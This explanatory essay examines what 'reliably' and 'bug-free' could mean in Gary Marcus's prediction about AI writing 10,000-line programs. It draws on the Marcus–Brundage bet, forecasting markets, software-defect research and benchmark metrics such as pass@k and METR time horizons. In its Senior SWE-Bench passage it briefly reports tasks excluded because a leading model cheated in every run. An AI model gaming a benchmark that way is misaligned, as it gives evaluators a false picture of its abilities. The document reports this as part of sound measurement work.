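# What "reliably" and "bug-free" mean when judging whether AI can write large software

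## The claim being judged and the terms it uses

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary English. People who follow the field disagree about how large a program they can write without mistakes, and how dependably. Much of that disagreement is about a prediction made in 2022 by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, emeritus professor at New York University and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims. He predicted that AI in 2029 would not be able to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines". Forecasters, bettors and commentators have reused the sentence since, often with a word changed or a condition left out. Marcus attached no number to "reliably" and no definition to "bug-free", so anyone judging the prediction has to supply both.

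### The prediction and its conditions

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said publicly that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the breadth and flexibility of the human mind) by 2029. A day later, Marcus's *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* proposed a $100,000 bet against it and listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in that year: follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, write large bug-free programs, and turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five, and in June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage them. Other backers raised the stake to $500,000 within a week of the offer, but Musk had not replied by 7 June 2022. Marcus (2022)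 argued that the money was meant to get people who talk up AI in public to stand by what they say.

The code prediction has more conditions than most retellings of it. The program must exceed 10,000 lines, which is about 200 printed pages at 50 lines a page. It must come "from natural language specification or by interactions with a non-expert user", so nobody with a programmer's training may steer the conversation. And Marcus added in brackets: "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count". (A library is ready-made code that programmers publish for others to reuse.)

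Marcus predicted that AI would fail at this task, so success from either a written description or a conversation would refute the prediction. He did not forbid the system to run, test and repair its own program before handing it over. He also did not specify which programs count. He wrote of an "arbitrary" kitchen and "arbitrary" proofs but not of arbitrary programs, so it is unclear whether a system that builds good websites but unusable compilers would qualify.

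### Faults, failures and tests

"Bug" can mean either a fault or a failure. A *fault* is a flaw in the code that can make the program misbehave. A *failure* is an occasion when the running program does not behave as it should. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if no user enters the input that triggers it. The *specification* states, in plain language or in logic, what the program should do.

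The usual way to look for faults is to *test* the program by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the correct one. A program that passes a thousand tests has behaved correctly on a thousand inputs, but "bug-free" means that it behaves correctly on every input it could receive, and a large program has too many possible inputs to try them all. *Formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a specification written in logic, covers every input, but someone first has to translate the plain-language description into logic.

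Engineers who do not expect zero faults use *defect density*, the number of faults found per thousand lines of code over a stated period of testing or use. Ten faults in 10,000 lines make a density of 1. Because the measure counts only faults that have been found, a low density can result from careful writing or from a limited search, and a density of zero does not show that the code is bug-free.

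### Whether "bug-free" means zero

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), a blog column on forecasting, restated the task as writing bug-free code of 10,000 lines or more from a description, leaving out "reliably", the non-expert user and the rule on libraries. One reader objected to the literal reading because people cannot consistently write such code either, certainly not without testing. A more charitable reading in the same discussion was that the code should have no catastrophic bugs, meaning bugs that leave the program essentially unusable. That is a much lower bar, and a reply objected that "non-functional" is fuzzy too, since plenty of software in daily use mostly works.

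Marcus's letter gives some support for judging AI against human experts. In it he defined AGI by "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and he ordered his five tasks from the easiest for most people to those that demand expertise, with code fourth. If the task is meant to be one that human experts can do, and human experts leave faults behind, then he cannot quite have meant zero faults. However, he wrote "bug-free", not "as good as an expert's", and a judge who substitutes the second standard is judging a different prediction. The choice matters less if expert teams do come close to zero faults in software of this size, which would have to be checked against their record.

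### The bet of December 2024

Two and a half years later, the code task became part of a bet with a second opponent and an earlier deadline. The opponent was Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected much faster progress than Marcus did. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*. Their list of ten tasks repeats the code task almost word for word, including the bracket on libraries. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. They describe two of the tasks as requiring abilities on a par with human experts. Judging by the list's order, those two are writing legal briefs and writing code, which is another reason to judge AI's code against human work.

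The two men agree on a panel of judges, who decide with "broad discretion". The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They assess whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, "say, 1 million dollars of compute + 10 person-weeks of effort" per task, and they may credit AI with a task that no system has attempted. The panel could therefore, in principle, accept the code task without seeing a finished program.

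The budget is generous for one program. A million dollars for 10,000 lines is $100 a line, or enough for a hundred separate attempts at $10,000 each. Marcus and Brundage don't say whether the best of a hundred attempts would count as "reliably". If the budget has to cover twenty programs, each gets $50,000 and half a person-week. Marcus and Brundage also don't say what work the person-weeks may include. Preparing the AI system for the job seems to be within the rules, since they allow some tailoring to the task, but having an engineer fix the program would be hard to reconcile with a "non-expert user".

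The bettors were far more exact about mathematical proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about that task, he and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had originally framed it, worked out a less demanding version, now in a footnote. The test proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions that are in existing libraries of formal mathematics or that can be found with a limited amount of further reading. The AI gets 20 papers from different areas and has to convert all 20, though a system that fails occasionally could still pass this test. No footnote defines "reliably" for code, so the number of programs, the pass mark and the method of choosing the programs are all unspecified. Part of the reason may be that a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof mechanically, whereas no comparable check exists for a program described in English.

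The result of the bet will not settle the code prediction. Brundage can win even if code is one of the two tasks that AI still fails, and Marcus can win even if AI writes flawless code, because the list also includes Pulitzer-caliber books and Nobel-caliber discoveries. AI could refute the 2022 prediction early by succeeding at the code task in 2027, but if it failed, the prediction would still have two years to run. Forecasters seem to have distinguished the bet from the 2022 predictions. On 6 January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, and the same page showed a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his original five tasks before 2030. By 16 October 2025, his chance of winning the bet had risen to 85.5%, according to Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*.

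In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year. At the end of the year, Marcus reported in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that none had solved more than four "(or maybe any)". Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of published forecasts, graded Marcus's forecast correct and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

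His remarks on code in particular have been less conclusive. Marcus (2025), in *AI Coding Fantasy meets Pac-Man*, asked how anyone could expect a high-quality Zelda clone the following year from AI that could not yet get Pac-Man right. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a viral essay describing AI models that wrote tens of thousands of lines, tested the result and revised it until satisfied, with nobody watching. Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026). In April, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus applied that description to Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, but added that it was not perfect "or even close". These views are consistent, because a tool may change how people program and still leave faults in most of what it writes.

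### Two forecasting questions

The Manifold market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, where traders bet play money, turns Marcus's 2022 sentence into a question that can be resolved. Its creator quoted Marcus in full but did not use his wording, calling "bug-free" "silly" and "untestable". The market instead requires a program of at least 10,000 lines with no more bugs than a human implementation. If one version has many small bugs and the other has a few significant ones, the creator decides by personal impression.

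The creator also dropped the rule on libraries, unsure what Marcus meant by it and whether he wanted 10,000 lines of assembly (the most basic language programmers write in). The code may instead use libraries, but no more than ordinary programmers do. Later clarifications lowered the bar further. The AI may ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once, as a hired consultant would, and it need only manage typical projects, not highly secure code or an efficient compiler. The creator sets no number for "reliably" here either, but did set one for mathematics. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, the AI must convert at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post to the preprint server arXiv in 2029. That is much more lenient than 20 out of 20, for what began as the same task.

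In June 2022, Matthew Barnett posted all five of Marcus's tasks as questions on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probability estimates. The title of the programming question keeps Marcus's "reliably", "bug-free" and 10,000 lines, with a deadline of 2030. The forecast was 88% on 20 October 2024, in a list beside Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, then 90% two days later and 95% by 23 November 2025. The 95% figure appears beside LordNPython's (2023) *When will a free and public AI be able to write*, which asked for "working" programs of 50,000 lines or more and ended in June 2024 with the result "annulled".

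The Manifold market stood at 80% on 12 July 2025. So the question that allows as many bugs as a human leaves had a lower forecast than the question with "bug-free" in its title had nine months earlier. Taken at face value, the two forecasts are inconsistent, since any program that meets the strict standard ought to meet the loose one. Different crowds, different dates and play money account for some of the gap, and the forecasters were probably also guessing how lenient the eventual ruling would be. Neither figure is therefore much evidence about whether AI will write 10,000 lines with literally no faults.

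### One program, four verdicts

Suppose the manager of a tool-hire shop writes a four-page description of the program she wants for bookings, deposits and invoices. An AI system delivers 12,000 lines of code, which call ready-made libraries for the database and the calendar, as a human programmer's code would. Six months of testing and use reveal six faults, a defect density of 0.5 per 1,000 lines. Five are minor, such as a misaligned column on the invoice. The sixth charges customers for an extra day whenever a hire spans the night the clocks go back. A contractor also writes a program from the same description, and the same six months of testing and use reveal nine faults in it, all minor.

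| Wording | Bugs allowed | Libraries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, read literally | None | No gluing together | Fails |
| Marcus and Brundage | None, subject to the panel's discretion | No gluing together | Open |
| Manifold | As many as in a human's version | As much as ordinary programmers use | Passes on the count, 6 against 9 |
| Charitable reading among readers of Astral Codex Ten | Any that leave the program usable | No rule | Passes |

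The Manifold pass is uncertain. The market's creator could reasonably rule either way, because one fault that overcharges customers may matter more than nine cosmetic ones.

Now suppose the manager gives the system the same four pages another 19 times, and gets 18 programs of similar quality and one that loses bookings. Many shopkeepers would call 19 usable programs out of 20 reliable. That 95% success rate would fall below the threshold Marcus and Brundage set for proofs and above the Manifold creator's 75%, but neither threshold applies to code.

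The number of failures also depends on when the judge counts them. If the shop opened in May, the overcharging fault was in the program from the first day but could not cause a failure until the clocks went back in the autumn. A judge would have found no overcharged customers in September and several in November, with the same 12,000 lines of code.

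## Deciding what counts as a bug

A judge needs a standard of correct behaviour to decide whether a program has a bug. The standard can be the written specification, a *reference program* (an existing program whose outputs count as correct), the intent of the person who asked for the program, or what a reasonable user would expect. A crash is a bug by any of these standards, but for much other behaviour the verdict depends on which standard the judge picks.

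Whether the tool-hire program's overcharge is a bug depends on which of these standards we use. Suppose the manager's four pages include the rule "charge one day for each 24 hours or part of 24 hours". A customer who collects a drill at nine on Saturday morning and returns it at nine on Sunday has normally had it for 24 hours, but for 25 if the clocks went back that night. The program then charges for two days, as the rule requires. If the shop's old program did the same for years, the new one is correct by both the written specification and the reference program. But the manager meant to charge one day for one night, and the customer expected to pay for one, so the program has a bug by the standards of intent and reasonable expectation.

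Both sides can read a written specification before the work starts, but four pages cannot settle every detail of a 12,000-line program. A reference program gives an answer for every input, including those nobody thought about, but its faults become part of the standard, and it exists only where someone has already written the program. The manager's intent is what she is paying for, though she may not know what she wants until she sees the screen. Reasonable expectation covers what is too obvious to write down, such as not deleting bookings, but it can conflict with intent. If the manager wants to keep the deposit on anything returned a minute late, many customers will think the charge is an error.

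Marcus's sentence allows the user to ask for a program through a written description or a conversation, and the two suggest different standards for what counts as a bug. The program can be checked against a written description, but after a conversation the only standard may be the user's own view of what she asked for.

### Knowing the right answer

After choosing a standard, a judge still needs a way to tell whether a particular output meets it. Testers call this a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on how to obtain one. It found that researchers had made much more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on checking the outputs. A computer can generate a million test bookings overnight, but in most industrial testing a person has to check by hand whether each price is correct.

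For some programs, not even a person knows the correct output. People write programs to simulate the effects of a new tax or a flood because they don't already know what those effects would be.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. Except in trivial cases, nobody can fully know which behaviours are right, and in general no usable oracle is both sound and complete. A test that checks only whether the program produced an invoice is unsound, because it accepts an invoice with the wrong total. A test that insists on "£40.00" is incomplete if "40.00 GBP" would have served as well, because it fails code that works.

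Nearly half of the surveyed publications, 317, derive the oracle from a formal specification. Another 76 rely on behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. In 245, the oracle comes from another source, such as an earlier version, the documentation or a second program that a different team wrote for the same task. If two such programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite experiments in which this happened more often than it would have if the failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

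A tester can also compare a program's outputs with each other. Renting a drill from Saturday morning to Sunday morning should cost the same this weekend as last weekend. A tester who checks that relation across a whole year will catch the clock fault without working out any prices. This method, *metamorphic testing*, finds only faults that break the chosen relation, so a program that overcharges every customer by the same amount would pass. The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic check is available and researchers can only reduce the human labour.

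### Bug reports about something else

A quicker way to count bugs is to use the reports that a project's users and developers have labelled "bug". In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked how reliable these labels are. They took 7,401 reports that developers had accepted and fixed, from five open-source projects, including the web server Tomcat and the search library Lucene. Kim Herzig read every report and used written rules to decide what kind of work had resolved it. Sascha Just then reread the 3,093 reports that Herzig wanted to relabel, without seeing the new labels. The reading took 725 hours.

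Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% led to something other than a code fix. Improvements to working features made up 9.0%, changes to documentation 5.1%, new features 3.9%, and reorganisation of the code 2.8%. The other 13.0% included test cases and packaging. The share of misfiled bug reports ranged from a quarter to two fifths across projects. Only 2.8% of feature requests and 2.3% of improvement requests turned out to be bugs. Herzig and colleagues suspect that users regard every problem as a bug, that many tracking systems preset the label to "bug", and that developers have little reason to correct the label after fixing the problem. Their sample leaves out complaints that developers rejected as intended behaviour, so it probably understates how often users and developers disagree.

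Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that the 33.8% also depends on their rules. One rule classes a change that brings an existing feature into line with its specification as an improvement. A judge who uses the written specification as the standard would call that mismatch a clear bug. A Tomcat user also complained that the server ignored a setting, and the developers corrected the spelling of the setting's name in the manual. Herzig and colleagues counted this as a documentation problem, since the code did what its developers intended. But anyone who had followed the manual exactly got a server that ignored the setting.

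The choice of what counts as a bug can greatly affect a comparison. If three of the nine faults in the contractor's tool-hire program turned out to be feature requests and complaints about the manual, the contractor and the AI would have six each. Even when everyone agrees that something is broken, the count depends partly on convention. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, point out that engineers count errors by the changes they make, so one failure whose repair changes five places in the code counts as five errors.

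**Slowness.** Herzig and colleagues classify an endless loop as a bug but a wasteful algorithm as a matter for improvement. The international standard on software maintenance, ISO/IEC 14764, makes a similar distinction. As Bernstein summarizes it in *The Maintenance of Software Products*, the standard groups faster performance with new features as "perfective" work, separate from the "corrective" work of removing defects. That convention suits a program that takes three seconds where one would do, but not a booking screen that takes four minutes, because the customer will have left by then. Slowness should count as a bug if the description sets a time limit or if the delay makes a function useless.

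A missing feature counts as a bug if the manager's description mentions it, as when the description mentions deposits and the program cannot take them. Adding gift vouchers that the description never mentions would be a new request. However, a judge who has chosen the manager's intent as the standard would also count needs that nobody wrote down.

**Poor maintainability.** Tangled code that behaves properly violates none of the four standards. It matters to whoever later changes the program, and may well cause bugs then, but Marcus's prediction is about bugs in the code as delivered. A judge can record poor maintainability separately.

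### Faults that hardly ever cause a failure

A fault may be a bug by every standard and still never trouble anyone. The best-known evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study at IBM, which traced failures in nine of the company's most widely used products to their causes. Cobb and Mills reproduce his figures and sort the faults by how long a user would wait, on average, before a given fault caused a failure.

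| Average wait for a failure (years of use) | Share of faults repaired | Share of failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

IBM had enough customers to observe 5,000 years of use, since 5,000 installations running for one year add up to that amount. The last column is each share of faults divided by its waiting time, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The pattern was nearly identical in all nine products, with between 31% and 34% of faults in the rarest class.

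Removing only the two most common classes would eliminate 53.7% of the failures but leave 98.6% of the faults in place. A program can therefore be highly reliable and nowhere near bug-free. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain the difference. Whether a program contains a fault is a yes-or-no fact about its code, but its reliability can only be a probability, because nobody knows which inputs will come next or where the undiscovered faults are. Reliability also varies between users, so a shop that always shuts for the last weekend of October will never encounter the clock fault.

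Engineers sometimes have good reason to leave a fault unfixed. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, mentions experiments in which one correction in seven was itself faulty. A fault that would cause a failure every 5,000 years is not worth repairing if the repair has a one-in-seven chance of introducing something worse. Some faults can never cause a failure, such as those in code that the program cannot reach.

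Rare faults can still cause harm, though. *Research Report: Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* points out that many errors, each unlikely to show itself, can together produce failures at a significant rate. A thousand faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years would together cause one about every five years. A supplier may also see failures from a rare fault routinely, because a single 5,000-year fault would cause about 200 failures a year across a million installations.

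Adams's classes also measure only how often a fault appears, not how much damage it does. Many teams grade damage separately, on a scale such as critical, major, minor and cosmetic, but these grades mean little until somebody defines them. For the tool-hire shop, "severe" might cover losing a booking, charging the wrong amount, showing one customer's details to another, or stopping the shop from trading. By that definition, the clock fault is severe even though it occurs on one night a year, while the misaligned invoice column is not, even though it occurs every day.

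The frequency figures fit security holes worst, because they describe people who are trying to use the program normally. An attacker looks for the one input that ordinary customers would not type in 5,000 years, and may find it in an afternoon. Jones's *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, a consultant's list of where defects come from, includes security flaws that stay invisible until someone exploits them. Six months without trouble is therefore very weak evidence of security, and a judge who cares about security has to have somebody try to break in. Security matters even under the lenient Manifold question, which covers small to medium projects that a median programmer at one of the biggest technology companies could do, because an employer would expect such a programmer to keep strangers out of the customer list.

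### Five readings of "bug-free"

"Bug-free" can mean at least five different things. These meanings can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest, but a program that satisfies a strong one may still fail a weaker one. A booking program, for example, can pass every hidden test and still lose a booking in its first week of use.

"Bug-free" can mean that no severe bug is found in a fixed period of use. One severe failure refutes a claim that software is bug-free in this sense, and a completed period without one confirms it, provided that people would have noticed a failure. Littlewood and Strigini observe that users of office software often cannot tell a real failure from their own misunderstanding, and blame themselves. Hatton adds that most crashes on personal computers leave no trace after a restart. Anyone judging the software therefore needs automatic logs as well as users' reports.

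The amount of use matters more than the time elapsed. Six months in one shop is half a year of use. If failures come at random, a fault of the most common kind in the IBM figures, with an average wait of 1.58 years, has about a 73% chance of going undetected for those six months. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a time *t₀* without failure, the chance of running for a further time *t* without failure is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After six months without failure, there is a 50% chance of another six and a one-in-eleven chance of another five years. IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter had a far stronger record. Cobb and Mills, who were promoting the methods behind its 63,000 lines of software, wrote that millions of people had used it for more than six years without anyone reporting a software failure.

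"Bug-free" is easiest to judge when it means that the software passes all hidden tests, because the judge can run the tests and have the answer the same day. One failed test refutes the claim, unless the test itself is wrong, and Jones lists faulty test cases among the origins of defects. Keeping the tests hidden stops the AI from tailoring its code to them. Passing them all rules out only the errors that occur on the inputs the testers chose and that their checks can detect.

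*No fault found by a fixed search effort.* The judge decides in advance how hard to look, for instance two reviewers for 40 hours each plus a week of automated testing. The program counts as bug-free if this search finds no agreed fault. Hatton notes that reviewers who read the code can find faults that would never cause a failure in the program's lifetime. This kind of search can therefore be stricter than any amount of use. A judge could follow Hatton's method to apply the same search to many programs. He looked for 100 well-known kinds of fault in 68 commercial packages written in C, over two million lines in all, and weighted each kind by severity from 0 to 1.

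A search that finds no bugs is only as good as the searchers. According to Ladkin (2005), the best statistical testing finds faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation, or about eleven years of continuous running. If the years in Adams's IBM data were also years of continuous running, 98.6% of the faults in that data caused failures less often than that. The judge can measure the searchers' skill by planting known faults in a copy of the program and counting how many they find.

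In one sense, "bug-free" means proved to meet a specification. A machine-checked proof establishes this for every input, and code without an accepted proof doesn't qualify, even if it is perfect. The proof covers only what is in the formal specification. If the specification treats every day as 24 hours long, a program that overcharges on the night the clocks change can still have a valid proof.

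Read literally, "bug-free" means having no fault at all. One fault shows that a program isn't bug-free, but nothing can fully confirm that it is. Use and testing leave some inputs untried, people looking for bugs miss some, and a proof can rest on a mistaken specification. The Manifold creator's complaint about the term is therefore half right. The literal reading also gives Marcus's prediction an advantage that has nothing to do with AI, because nobody could ever show that a program was bug-free, whoever wrote it.

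When a verdict is due by a fixed date, the first three readings are the practical ones for most programs, and a judge can combine them. The tool-hire program might have to pass a set of hidden tests, go through 80 hours of expert review with no severe fault found, and then run in twenty shops for six months. That would give ten years of use, enough to expose most faults that cause a failure every 1.58 years but almost none that cause one every 5,000 years.

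### Who decides disputed cases

In an ordinary software project, the person who reports a problem labels it, and the developers decide whether to act on it. Neither is neutral, because reporters want the problem fixed and developers may prefer to hear that their code was right and the manual wrong. Herzig and colleagues add that developers disagree with one another about what a bug is.

Written rules reduce disagreement but don't end it. Even with shared rules and the full history of each repair, Herzig and Just disagreed on the category of 340 of the 3,093 reread reports, about one in nine. They settled these together and refined the rules as they went. The panel in the bet between Marcus and Brundage could do the same. The Manifold question has a single judge, so there is no second reading to compare.

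Misclassifying a problem matters most when "bug-free" means zero bugs, because a single disputed report, such as one about a misspelled setting in a manual, can then decide the question. One doubtful case seldom changes the result when a judge is comparing six faults with nine. A strict judge therefore most needs to settle the standard, the severity classes and the treatment of slowness and missing features before seeing any program. Such a judge also most needs two people to classify each reported problem separately, without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote the code.

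## Setting a success rate and the number of trials that can show it

One flawless program would not show that AI writes flawless programs "reliably", because the word implies a rate. A judge has to decide which rate to measure. It could be the share of repeated attempts at one task that succeed, the share of different tasks the system completes successfully, or how often a finished program fails per hour or per use. The tool-hire manager who submitted the same four pages 20 times measured repeated attempts at one task. If she had submitted one description from each of 20 different businesses, she would have measured success across tasks. Neither rate measures how often the program she installs will misprice a booking.

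Suppose one system always writes booking programs perfectly but always fails at payroll, while a second system succeeds half the time at each. Both average 50% on a list that is half bookings and half payroll. But the manager only wants booking programs, so the first system will always work for her and the second will work only half the time. Real systems fall somewhere between the two. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

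A success rate across tasks also depends on which tasks are included. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' use of AI agents. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Four monitoring tasks for every coding task would give a success rate of 68%, and the reverse mix would give 36%. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved, so even a rising rate is hard to interpret.

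Marcus's phrase "reliably construct" most naturally means succeeding across many tasks, each with its own description and one delivered program. The definition of "bug-free" then covers how often a delivered program fails in use.

### Any of *k* attempts, or all of them

Researchers who run an AI system several times on the same task summarize the results in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI on multi-stage data analysis, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues, and pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

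pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

If a system succeeds on 90% of attempts, the chance that all 8 attempts succeed is 0.9^8, or 43%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.999999%. At a 50% success rate, the figures are 0.4% and 99.6%, so a company can describe that system as almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed, depending on which figure it quotes.

Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark from the company Snorkel, now reports both measures. Snorkel runs each model three times on each task and excludes tasks on which a leading model cheated in every run, which leaves 95 (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). Three models tied for first place on single attempts, each solving 33 tasks (34.7%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best scores on both pass@3 and pass^3. The three tied models differed widely in which tasks they solved. All three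 solved only 13 tasks, while at least one solved 55. A judge could therefore put the success rate of "AI" on these tasks at 14% or 58%, depending on whether all three models must solve a task or just one.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests how well coding agents answer questions about existing code, write tests and reorganise programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of single attempts but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. If every task were equally difficult, the formula would predict only about 8% (0.435^3), so the model must pass some tasks nearly every time. Models with similar single-attempt scores can also differ in consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 34.9% of single attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 31.6%, but Opus passed all three attempts on 22.9% of tasks and Sonnet on 14.4%.

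The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can grow very large with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test of AI on 507 business workflows, with 20 runs of each. The workflows aren't programming tasks, but 20 runs can reveal inconsistency that three would miss. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 (pass^20) was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. An older model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 46.3% of single attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would almost certainly have completed every task at least once and none of them 20 times. Instead, it failed every run on 77 tasks and succeeded on every run on 44.

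Which measure matters depends on whether anybody can recognise a good program. If a company has hidden tests that can pick out a correct program among 20, the relevant measure is pass@20, the chance that at least one of the 20 is correct. A shop manager with no such tests will install the first program that looks right, so the single-attempt rate matters to her. A chain that commissions 20 programs and needs every one to work needs to know the chance that all 20 succeed. Marcus's "non-expert user" is in the manager's position, which is a reason not to let the bettors spend their million-dollar budget on a hundred attempts and have an expert choose the best.

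### A threshold based on the cost of failure

A judge can derive a pass mark by asking when a sensible buyer would give the work to AI instead of a person. Let *c_A* and *c_H* be the cost of the work when the AI or the human does it, *p_A* and *p_H* their success rates, and *F* the cost of a failure, including the harm and the repair. On average, AI is the cheaper choice when

*c_A* + (1 − *p_A*)*F* < *c_H* + (1 − *p_H*)*F*,

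which rearranges to

*p_A* > *p_H* − (*c_H* − *c_A*)/*F*.

Suppose a contractor charges $10,000 and succeeds 95% of the time, and the AI costs $250. If a failure costs $20,000, the AI breaks even with the contractor at a success rate of about 46%. The break-even rate rises to 85% if a failure costs $100,000 and to 94% if it costs $1 million. An AI that succeeds half the time can therefore be a sensible choice for a hobby club's membership list but a terrible one for a hospital's drug records.

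As long as the AI is cheaper, the threshold never exceeds the human's success rate, however costly a failure is. This supports reading "reliably" as "about as reliably as people do". But the formula assumes that a failure costs the same whoever causes it, which may be false. An insured contractor might pay for the damage, and a contractor's mistake affects one shop, while one AI model could make the same mistake in thousands of shops. If a failure costs $1 million from the contractor and $2 million from the AI, the threshold becomes 97%, above the contractor's 95%.

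A good check greatly lowers the threshold. Suppose the buyer can pay $1,000 for a check that always distinguishes a good program from a bad one, and she tries again whenever a program fails it. Each correct program from the contractor then costs $11,000/0.95, or about $11,600. Each correct program from the AI costs $1,250/*p_A*, so the AI is cheaper above a success rate of about 11%, no matter how much harm a faulty program would do. This assumes that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success, which isn't true of tasks that the AI always fails. It also assumes that the check is perfect. If it misses some faulty programs, the buyer must again include the cost of failure.

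The $250 is also a low estimate for ambitious work. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents' work a day at the company's public prices, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated that people achieve each 1% of speedup for about $2,500. People became more cost-effective at budgets between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

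For equipment that can kill people, engineers set thresholds by the consequences of failure, without asking what a human alternative would cost. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions such as shutting down an overheating boiler. Engineers choose a level based on how bad an accident would be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could escape it. For a function that operates only occasionally, SIL 1 permits a dangerous failure fewer than one in ten times the function is needed, and SIL 4 permits fewer than one in 10,000. These thresholds apply to the running system, not to the share of programs that a supplier gets right. By the same logic, someone judging AI could demand more of a system that writes boiler controls than of one that writes booking software.

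### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measure of AI's ability on software tasks can change by a factor of ten depending on the success rate chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

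In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks, a record at the time. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. GPT-5, the leader that August, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon therefore more than doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

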